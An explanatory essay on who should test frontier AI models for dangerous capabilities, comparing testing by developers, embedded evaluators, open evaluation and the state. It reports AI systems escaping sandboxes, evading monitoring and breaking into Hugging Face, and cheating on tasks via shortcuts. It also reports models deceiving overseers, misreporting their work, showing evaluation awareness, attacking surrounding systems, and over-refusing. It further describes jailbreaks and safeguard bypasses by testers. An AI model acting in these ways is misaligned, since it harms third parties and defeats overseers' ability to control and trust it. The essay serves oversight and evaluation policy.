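# Who should test frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities: developers, independent evaluators, the public or the state

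## How dangerous capabilities are tested, and who tests them now

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or attacking a well-defended computer network. Most of these evaluations concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The few companies that develop these models control access to them and run most of the tests themselves. They also choose which outsiders may take part and how much to publish. They use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

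Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is only a few years old. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK government's AI Security Institute judged the science too new for any evaluation to certify a model as safe.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

The biology tests on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, followed the usual sequence. OpenAI described them in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to explain how it was tested and what the results were.

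An evaluation starts from an account of how harm would come about. The developer is in charge of this step, though it takes advice. OpenAI's internal rules for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, set two levels for biology. A model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesizes that novices are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI also wrote three detailed attack scenarios, which it showed to selected outsiders but withholds from the public.

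Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone release a pathogen, so testers build substitute tasks. For Astra, OpenAI used four sets of questions at the High level. One consists of 322 virology problems from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each problem presents a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and four to ten statements about it. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material, so a high score is evidence of general skill in a virology laboratory, and any conclusion about weapons is an inference from that skill. Outsiders wrote or helped write several of OpenAI's question sets, but OpenAI chose which to use and when to retire them.

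Question sets require the least effort. The AI Security Institute also gives models multi-step tasks in a simulated computer environment, has experts probe them by hand, and runs human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Its automated tests take a few days, while its most intensive tests can take several weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one uplift study at Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

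Tasks can also have flaws that are easy to miss. In a protein-binding test, OpenAI asked models to find the true binders among five candidates without telling them how many there were. Some early versions of the model worked out the number from a variable in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading transcripts, and someone who saw only the final score could not have noticed it. The flaw contributed to the decision to drop the test.

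### Getting the model to show what it can do

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It matters because a model can score low either because it lacks the ability or because the tester failed to bring it out. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) therefore tries to give models every advantage. Its researchers searched for the best prompts, supplied tools and trained models further on relevant tasks, TIME reported in March 2024. If a model still fell far short, METR was fairly confident that it would also fall short in real-world use.

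Much of the effort in testing goes into the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model alone scored well below human experts on most of the US government testers' biology questions, but did better with bioinformatics tools, sometimes outperforming the experts. A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and even a careful test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI describes its own results for Astra this way, since other prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more.

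Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

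Refusals also make dangerous capabilities harder to test. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and add filters to block whatever gets past the training. Testers can learn little about a model's ability from a refusal, and attackers can often get round it. Both the US and the UK institutes broke through the safeguards on the Claude model they tested in 2024. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has no filters or trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the two versions of OpenAI's model on designing genetic sequences that slip past the screening used by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The version meant for launch refused outright. The helpful-only version set a record, finding a known though impractical method that beat a commercial screening algorithm on most attempts.

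Turning off the filters alone is not enough, because the model can still refuse tasks. When SecureBio tested the earlier GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the filters off but the trained refusals in place, the model declined so many protein-design tasks that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions. Some refusals also contained usable answers, which makes them awkward to score.

All of this is possible with black-box access, in which a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. White-box access also lets the tester examine or alter the model's internals. Testing a helpful-only model through an ordinary interface is still black-box testing, though it reveals more. An outside tester can choose its own prompts and methods, but the developer decides which version of the model the tester gets and for how long.

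### From a score to a decision

It is hard to interpret a test score without first deciding what score would be worrying. For the virology questions, OpenAI based its baseline on SecureBio's results from 36 human virologists, who averaged 22.1%. The 78th-percentile score was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as its estimate for an 80th-percentile expert. It set baselines for two of the other tests in a similar way, and for the tacit-knowledge test it used the experts' most common answers.

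| Test for the High level | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

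OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four thresholds, though on the plain scores it passed only two. It passed the tacit-knowledge threshold only in the last column, where OpenAI assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly. That assumption is cautious, but there are other ways to score refusals. If a model gets *C* questions right out of *N* and refuses *R*, OpenAI's adjusted score is (*C* + *R*)/*N*, while SecureBio drops the refused questions and reports *C*/(*N* − *R*). SecureBio's own run of the virology test, on a pre-release version of Astra, gave a score of 57.8%. The choice of method doesn't change the virology result, because every figure is far above 31%, but it could easily change the result for a model near a threshold.

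Thresholds for the Critical level have a weaker basis, because tasks such as predicting how a virus will evolve have no obvious human baseline. OpenAI set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all of these thresholds.

OpenAI then treated the model as High in biology, as a precaution, and kept the corresponding safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI describes no outside party with a vote in this decision or in its decision about hacking. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it planned to limit the most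 advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. A developer can evidently reach a verdict that delays its own product, but OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, weighed the evidence and judged its own protections.

### The testers

Developers' own teams do the largest share of the testing, often with hired help. In Anthropic's bioweapons trial, according to the Future of Life Institute, two contractors supplied the participants and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Such testing is still self-assessment, because the company that built the model tests it and judges the risk.

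Among nonprofit evaluators, SecureBio covers biology, METR concentrates on what models can do autonomously, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives the people overseeing it. Their independence has practical limits. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026 that SecureBio received four business days with Astra instead of the agreed five.

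Commercial evaluators do similar work. Irregular, a security firm, tested OpenAI's Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but according to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts reported working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, though they and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". The strongest published evidence for the Critical rating appears to come from OpenAI itself, which is withholding the product names and details while the flaws may remain unpatched.

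Government institutes test models by agreement with the developers. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. In July 2025 a CAISI team searched for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI called this a new kind of collaboration.

Unaffiliated researchers, who have no agreement with the developer, work with released models and public benchmarks, so they normally face the refusals and filters that invited testers can ask to have removed. Developers use some of the same benchmarks. For example, a university group can run SEC-bench Pro, a public test of whether a model can find flaws in browser engines, on any model it can access. OpenAI ran it on Astra, found the public grading software inadequate and reported an improvement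 to its maintainer.

### From ARC Evals to evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing of frontier models began with very few people. Beth Barnes left her research job at OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. Her project started as ARC Evals, within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became the separate organisation METR in December 2023, as TIME recounted. Barnes and her team first asked whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and copy itself across the internet. They believed that no model then on the market could.

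Governments followed in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and began building its AI safety institute. In August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models before and after release.

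Soon after, the US and UK institutes ran their first joint test, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results on 19 November 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* noted that this was also the first evaluation the US institute had produced. The institutes ran separate tests of biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. NIST called the findings preliminary because time and resources were limited. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October, but the institutes didn't publish them until four weeks after the release, and the UK institute withheld its biology findings. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* says METR also assessed the model. The institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1, which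 was released that December.

In these arrangements, the developer sent a model to an outside evaluator. That began to change in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access close to an employee's. NPR described it as the field's first embedded partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed interest in a similar one.

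There are four competing proposals for who should test frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities. The first would leave testing to the developer, which knows the model best and can test it earliest. The second would bring independent evaluators into the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff and control over their own methods. The third, open evaluation, would let any qualified person test a model without the developer's permission, using public methods and publishing the results. The fourth would give the task to the state, or to auditors whom developers must admit by law.

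## The case for testing by the developer

Developers usually hold that a company's own tests should come first and be the main basis for its decisions, and that outsiders can usefully check parts of the work. The industry's fullest statement of this view is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds one developer's advice to the outsiders it works with. Neither document was written to defend self-assessment, so a reader has to infer part of the argument from the conditions they set for outsiders and from OpenAI's handling of its Astra models in 2026.

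### Knowledge, timing and security

According to the Forum, internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and of how they developed them. This matters most for elicitation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated computer networks when its harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information as a session grows long. An outsider with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model, perhaps without realising it. Results also depend on how many tokens, the units of text a model processes, the test allows. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in its own simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit.

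This is a good argument for involving the developer, but a weaker one for leaving the testing to it, because a company can pass on much of what it knows. OpenAI already gives outside evaluators guidance on elicitation, and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. Skilled outsiders can also catch problems without having trained the model. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

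The developer's advantage in timing is harder to share with outsiders. The company can test a model throughout its training, when some of the danger arises. When OpenAI planned its safeguards for Astra, it considered two ways the model could cause severe harm by hacking: a malicious user could direct it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second can happen inside the company, before any outsider has access to the model. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got round restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI caught the agent through monitoring rather than a planned test, but an evaluator who receives a finished model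 for a week can't do anything comparable.

Developers can also act quickly. In early August 2026, OpenAI evaluated Astra internally over a few days and concluded one night that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. An outside evaluator would first have needed an agreement, a secure place to work and access to an unfinished model.

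Security is the Forum's main reason for limiting what outsiders get. It wants them to receive only the information they need, and only after they have shown they can protect it. It is particularly concerned about training data and about weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Some tests also require a version with fewer safeguards than the public one, which would be valuable to a thief. But tests run in-house can also lead to security breaches. In July 2026, agents from one of OpenAI's own evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

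In the Forum's account, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and outside assessments complement the company's governance without replacing it. The Forum doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is accountability. If the company can point to an evaluator's approval, and the evaluator can reply that it saw only what the company showed it, neither takes full responsibility for a bad decision. This is a good reason for the developer to make the decision, but a weaker reason for it to do the testing, since a company can take sole responsibility for a decision and still let others gather and examine the evidence.

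### The role left to outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum describes several roles for outsiders. They may check the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design, or assessing whether the results support its conclusions. They may also test the model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards. Or they may help the company build its tests without judging its claims. For models far from a dangerous threshold, the Forum thinks a targeted check of the developer's work may be enough.

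The industry's own association accepts that in-house testers miss some of the flaws in their testing. It reports that rerunning a test often exposes mistakes in how the developer ran it, biased scoring, or a sensitivity to small changes of wording that the original team never explored. Reviewers of safety arguments also find people treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, or citing only the data that suit them.

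The Forum nevertheless sees practical limits to outside checking. Rerunning everything takes a lot of time and computing power, and may expose trade secrets. Few organisations can do the work, and they have no common technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare. The Forum leaves the developer to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

OpenAI's advice is mostly about the quality of outside reports. It wants evaluators to say exactly which claim each test supports, because different claims need different setups. To find the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest credible harness and a generous budget. To compare two models, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, it should use the strongest attack that the expected adversary could mount, which may include custom software. In such a test of GPT-5.5, the UK institute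 used Codex to build a harness that preserved a successful way round the safeguards and applied it to all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to check for anything that could distort a score, such as refusals, broken tasks, leaked answers, or a model that cheats or deliberately underperforms. These requests are reasonable, and readers could fairly ask developers to meet them in their own system cards.

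In return, OpenAI supplies some material that outsiders could not otherwise get. Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research have had access to reasoning traces, which record a model's intermediate reasoning during a test. Apollo used them to study whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it understood that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of abilities. The model still answered correctly, but the traces contained at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as people intend, in 52% of these samples and 0% of the comparison samples. Without the traces, Apollo would have had only the correct answers, which look reassuring on their own.

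In its playbook, OpenAI does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, and says this needs more work. The gap is significant because OpenAI held back a model four months later on the basis of misalignment tests.

### Results that cost the company something

OpenAI's Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra is evidence that a company can find its own product too dangerous. OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but instead of dismissing it, the company built a harder test from 20 newer browser flaws. While working on these, the model discovered and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. This result was more worrying than the original score, and the harder test became part of the basis for the designation.

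Acting on the finding had drawbacks for OpenAI and its customers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns. It could have put OpenAI on a different release schedule from Anthropic while both prepared for expected stock-market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards might wrongly interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), work unrelated to cybersecurity.

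It is unclear how much of the delay the capability tests caused. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but it attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in. The designation may also have helped OpenAI commercially, since calling a model the first to reach Critical advertises how capable it is. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after announcing the designation.

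The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is more telling because OpenAI's tests counted against its own model. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not, because the model had fallen short in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the task it had permission to do. These were failures of conduct, so the tests were not strictly a dangerous-capability evaluation, but OpenAI was judging its own product in the same way.

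OpenAI gave up a model that was in some ways more useful than the one it was already selling. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Astra was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles.

Later events make the decision harder to assess. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so customers got their upgrade roughly two to seven weeks later than planned. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on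 its work. That sounds close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The successor may well have been much better than the shelved model, but outsiders would need both models' scores to tell. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal's report did not name them.

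Both cases show that a developer's own tests can produce an unwelcome result and that its leadership will sometimes act on one. They can't show what share of worrying results companies act on. Companies announce some of their decisions to act, but the public has no way to count the worrying results. The two Astra decisions would look the same from outside whether OpenAI had acted on two worrying results out of two or two out of twenty. Companies also have more reason to publicise restraint than a warning they chose to ignore, so announced cases are a poor sample. More of them would strengthen the evidence that self-restraint is possible, but would reveal little about how common it is.

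### Testing by a rival

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, which gave each company's models an expert tester with no reason to judge them favorably. Each company ran its in-house tests through the other's public API, and each relaxed some of the filters around its own models so the tests could run. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reported Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

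Most of the tests examined how the models tend to behave rather than whether they have dangerous abilities. In the largest part of Anthropic's work, a version of Claude without trained refusals played the user in simulated conversations, starting from 250 prompts. Another copy of Claude scored the results, usually without being told which model it was scoring. The scores for cooperation with misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

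Each company found that the other's models matched or beat its own on some tests. Bowman and colleagues judged o3 comparable to or better than Anthropic's public models on most of the evaluations. They were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Given a system prompt that encouraged cooperation, these models gave detailed help when simulated users asked about bombs and terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. OpenAI found the Claude models best at keeping to an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's trained refusals. It also found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time in tests of factual accuracy.

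The exercise is also the best evidence for the developers' argument from knowledge. Anthropic ran many of its tests in a text-only harness built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Its tests also couldn't draw on the OpenAI models' private reasoning. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's in a test of whether models can carry out sabotage without a monitoring model noticing. But Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their own setup, which discarded the OpenAI models' private reasoning between turns. If a leading developer couldn't measure OpenAI's models fairly with OpenAI's cooperation, a small nonprofit will find it even harder.

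Another problem was that OpenAI built its test of conflicting instructions from prompts that people had found while attacking particular models, then replayed them on Claude. A model can do well on such a test because its weaknesses differ from those of the models originally attacked. For these reasons, both companies warned against precise comparisons.

A rival brings tests the developer hasn't thought of, and it can publish unflattering results about a product it doesn't sell. But this exercise covered only released models, so it came too late to affect the decisions to release them. It also depended on each company's willingness to take part. Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use could work on a larger scale.

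### Setting the test and marking it

The main objection to self-assessment is that the company sets the test, marks it and has much to gain from a good result. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg, and Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut. Testers can tilt results in the company's favour without falsifying anything, because they choose which scenarios to build, how long to keep trying and when a result is good enough. Evidence is needed to show whether developers' results are actually biased in this way.

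A company can also miss things in good faith because it sees only the results of tests it thought of. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Mint reports that in different simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Both findings may be correct because the scenarios differ, but OpenAI's results alone gave no hint of the problem.

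Developers reply in part that they bind themselves in advance. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the thresholds, so it committed itself to a standard without knowing which product would meet it. This limits how far a company can change the standard when a launch is at stake. But the definition of Critical still leaves room for judgment, since it refers to attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without specifying how many or how hardened. The public learned only that GPT-6.1 fell below the threshold, without learning where the threshold was.

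Developers can also cite cautious scoring, such as OpenAI's treatment of refusals in its biology tests, and open record-keeping. After Astra's launch, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations, logged the change in the system card and added Astra's results on the new versions. This is good practice, but such a log can't cover any test the company might have altered or dropped before publishing the card.

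Finally, the Frontier Model Forum proposes outside confirmation of test results, and accepts that people inside the company can do some open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the teams responsible for the original tests. It suggests that outsiders concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, such as a model that falls just short of being able to do AI research by itself. This is good advice, because a company under pressure would be most tempted to read these results generously. But the developer decides whether to ask for confirmation and what to share, and outsiders can't recheck results it doesn't disclose.

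## The case for independent evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company can ask about results the developer hasn't disclosed and examine a model months before its release. People in the field call this embedded evaluation or embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed proposal in which the evaluator usually works in the company's offices and has the same access as an employee doing a similar risk assessment.

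### What a test of the finished model misses

Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may already have been using it to write code, run experiments and train other models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks may arise during this period. For example, a model might start running itself on the company's systems without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Evaluators who get the model just before release can still learn its capabilities, but they can't prevent anything it did while the company was using it internally.

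Testing a model on its own also reveals little about the company that runs it. The danger from an AI agent at work inside a developer depends on the tasks and permissions staff give it, on whether monitoring covers everything it does, and on how people respond to an alarm. A developer could build a copy of this set-up for outsiders to test remotely, but they would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, as Charnock and colleagues point out. The copy would also soon be out of date, because the company changes its models, tools and permissions so often.

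Apollo's remaining argument concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards. Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness when it tested GPT-5.5. Evaluators inside a company can also look at records of a model's ordinary work, where it is less likely to treat the situation as a test.

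Supporters of embedding evaluators often cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of internal models in a sandbox, which should have kept them off the open internet. The models exploited a flaw in the sandbox, evaded OpenAI's monitoring and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they were trying to cheat on the test. Because the harm happened during development, a test of the finished model would have come too late.

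Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations from misconfigured test environments, and one of Meta's models reportedly did the same to another company. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is an allegation, but even the admitted cases show that a model can do damage before its release.

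Whether embedded evaluators would have prevented the break-in is much less certain. OpenAI's staff had all the access they needed and still missed the flaw. Outsiders might have done better because they had no product to finish and could spend all their time looking for such flaws. In early pilots, outsiders found weaknesses in a developer's internal monitoring that the developer hadn't known about, which gives this some support.

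The argument is also weaker for some dangerous capabilities than for others. Whether a model can help a novice make a virus depends mostly on the model and its safeguards, and SecureBio can learn a lot about that through an ordinary interface if it gets a helpful-only version. But with hacking and autonomous action, a model can do harm by itself from inside the company, so an evaluator has to examine the model together with the permissions and monitoring around it.

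### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigate what its agents had done. At first they had only two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

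The investigators got some of the benefits of working on site. They could ask how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing, and they asked for a more comprehensive set of transcripts when they found limitations in the ones they had received. Outsiders can make the same requests remotely, but Charnock and colleagues expect such requests to go more smoothly in person, especially when the material is sensitive.

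However, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't put the model in a similar situation, change one detail and see whether it behaved differently. Such experiments are among the best ways to find out why a model did something.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output often left out key details, or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He also said the field lacked good ways to follow what AI agents are doing when many of them work together.

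Some of these limits came from OpenAI, which decided how long the team could stay and what it could access. More generous terms would have removed them, but following many agents at once would still have been difficult, and evaluators working inside the company will face the same difficulty. Even so, without the team's work, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its own failure. Evaluators already in place in July could have started sooner, because they would have known the systems and signed their legal agreements.

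### Security and expertise

Charnock and colleagues think security can be a reason to let outside evaluators into the company, although developers cite it as a reason to keep them at a distance. Remote testers need credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole credentials that gave deep access to a model might be able to copy its weights or remove its safety controls. An evaluator on site can work on a company device in a secure room, and the company can log what happens there and check what leaves the building.

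But people inside an office learn things by accident. They overhear conversations, see systems unrelated to their assignment, and pick up practical knowledge that would help a competitor. Among other remedies, the paper proposes separating evaluators from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a rival. With a strict enough waiting period, an evaluator could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be able to move directly to a competitor.

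Apollo Research concedes that developers know more about their own training runs than any outsider could, but argues that detecting scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers, also takes skills that building models does not. An outside organisation can gather people with those skills and spread the cost of their research over several developers. The full benefit depends on more than one developer taking part. It also depends on finding enough skilled people, since organisations that put staff inside companies may have to take them off pre-release tests.

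### Designing an embedded assessment

The phrase "employee-like access" is imprecise, because an employee can work on one narrow project for a month or have access to the whole company for years. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask what evaluators should examine, what information they should get, how long they should stay, when they should come, on what terms, and what should happen when they find something serious. The researchers treat publication as a separate question.

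The paper proposes that evaluators start with three areas of the company's internal use of AI. They would check whether monitoring detects harmful behaviour and whether staff follow up its warnings. They would examine the restrictions on internal agents and test whether the agents can get round them. They would also look for deception and other signs of misalignment throughout a model's life. The paper starts with these areas because they matter for safety, seem feasible to assess soon, and are hard to examine properly from outside. It also proposes widening the scope later, for example to the security of model weights.

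Evaluators inside the company get information from its infrastructure, people and documents, and can use each source to find gaps in the others. For example, a document may describe a monitoring system that covers every agent, but the engineer who runs it may know of an exception, and evaluators can check the logs to see how often it occurs. The company should give evaluators whatever else they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason.

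An assessment can last for a fixed period, run until the evaluators have finished, or continue indefinitely. It can take place when the company chooses, at agreed regular intervals, after an incident, or unannounced. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, because models and safeguards change so quickly that a finding may be out of date within months. A company with permanent evaluators also has less opportunity to prepare for a visit. They accept regular visits, with extra ones after incidents, as a temporary substitute.

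The parties would settle the terms before work begins, including access rights, the handling of secrets, the evaluators' independence and legal protection. Legal protection can matter to both sides. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and an AI developer might fear a similar order. If embedding stays voluntary, companies that agree to it take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid.

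The company would name a senior employee accountable for its response to the findings. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually the worst could go to a government body. None of these steps lets the evaluators stop a training run or a release, which is a serious limit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

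### The September pledges and the Forum's conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to control the pace of frontier development, starting with embedded evaluators. He said Anthropic was committing to them unilaterally. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

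Evaluators responded quickly with conditions of their own. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared as an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. The developer can't own or govern them, do significant other business with them, or make their payment depend on what they find.
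2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
3. Evaluators must be able to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, with only limited redactions, and to speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering work, whether through lawsuits or by putting their funding at risk.
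5. Evaluators must have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories want conditions like these to be standardised and enforceable. They cite the example of AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for outside evaluations, and its early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. A common standard would make it harder for a company to offer one evaluator weak terms and then present them as normal to the next.

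Some of the signatories work for organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, that stand to get more work if embedding spreads. This conflict of interest makes their enthusiasm weaker evidence for the idea. It gives less reason to doubt the conditions, because several of them would restrict what evaluators themselves may accept.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six-member team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic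 grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

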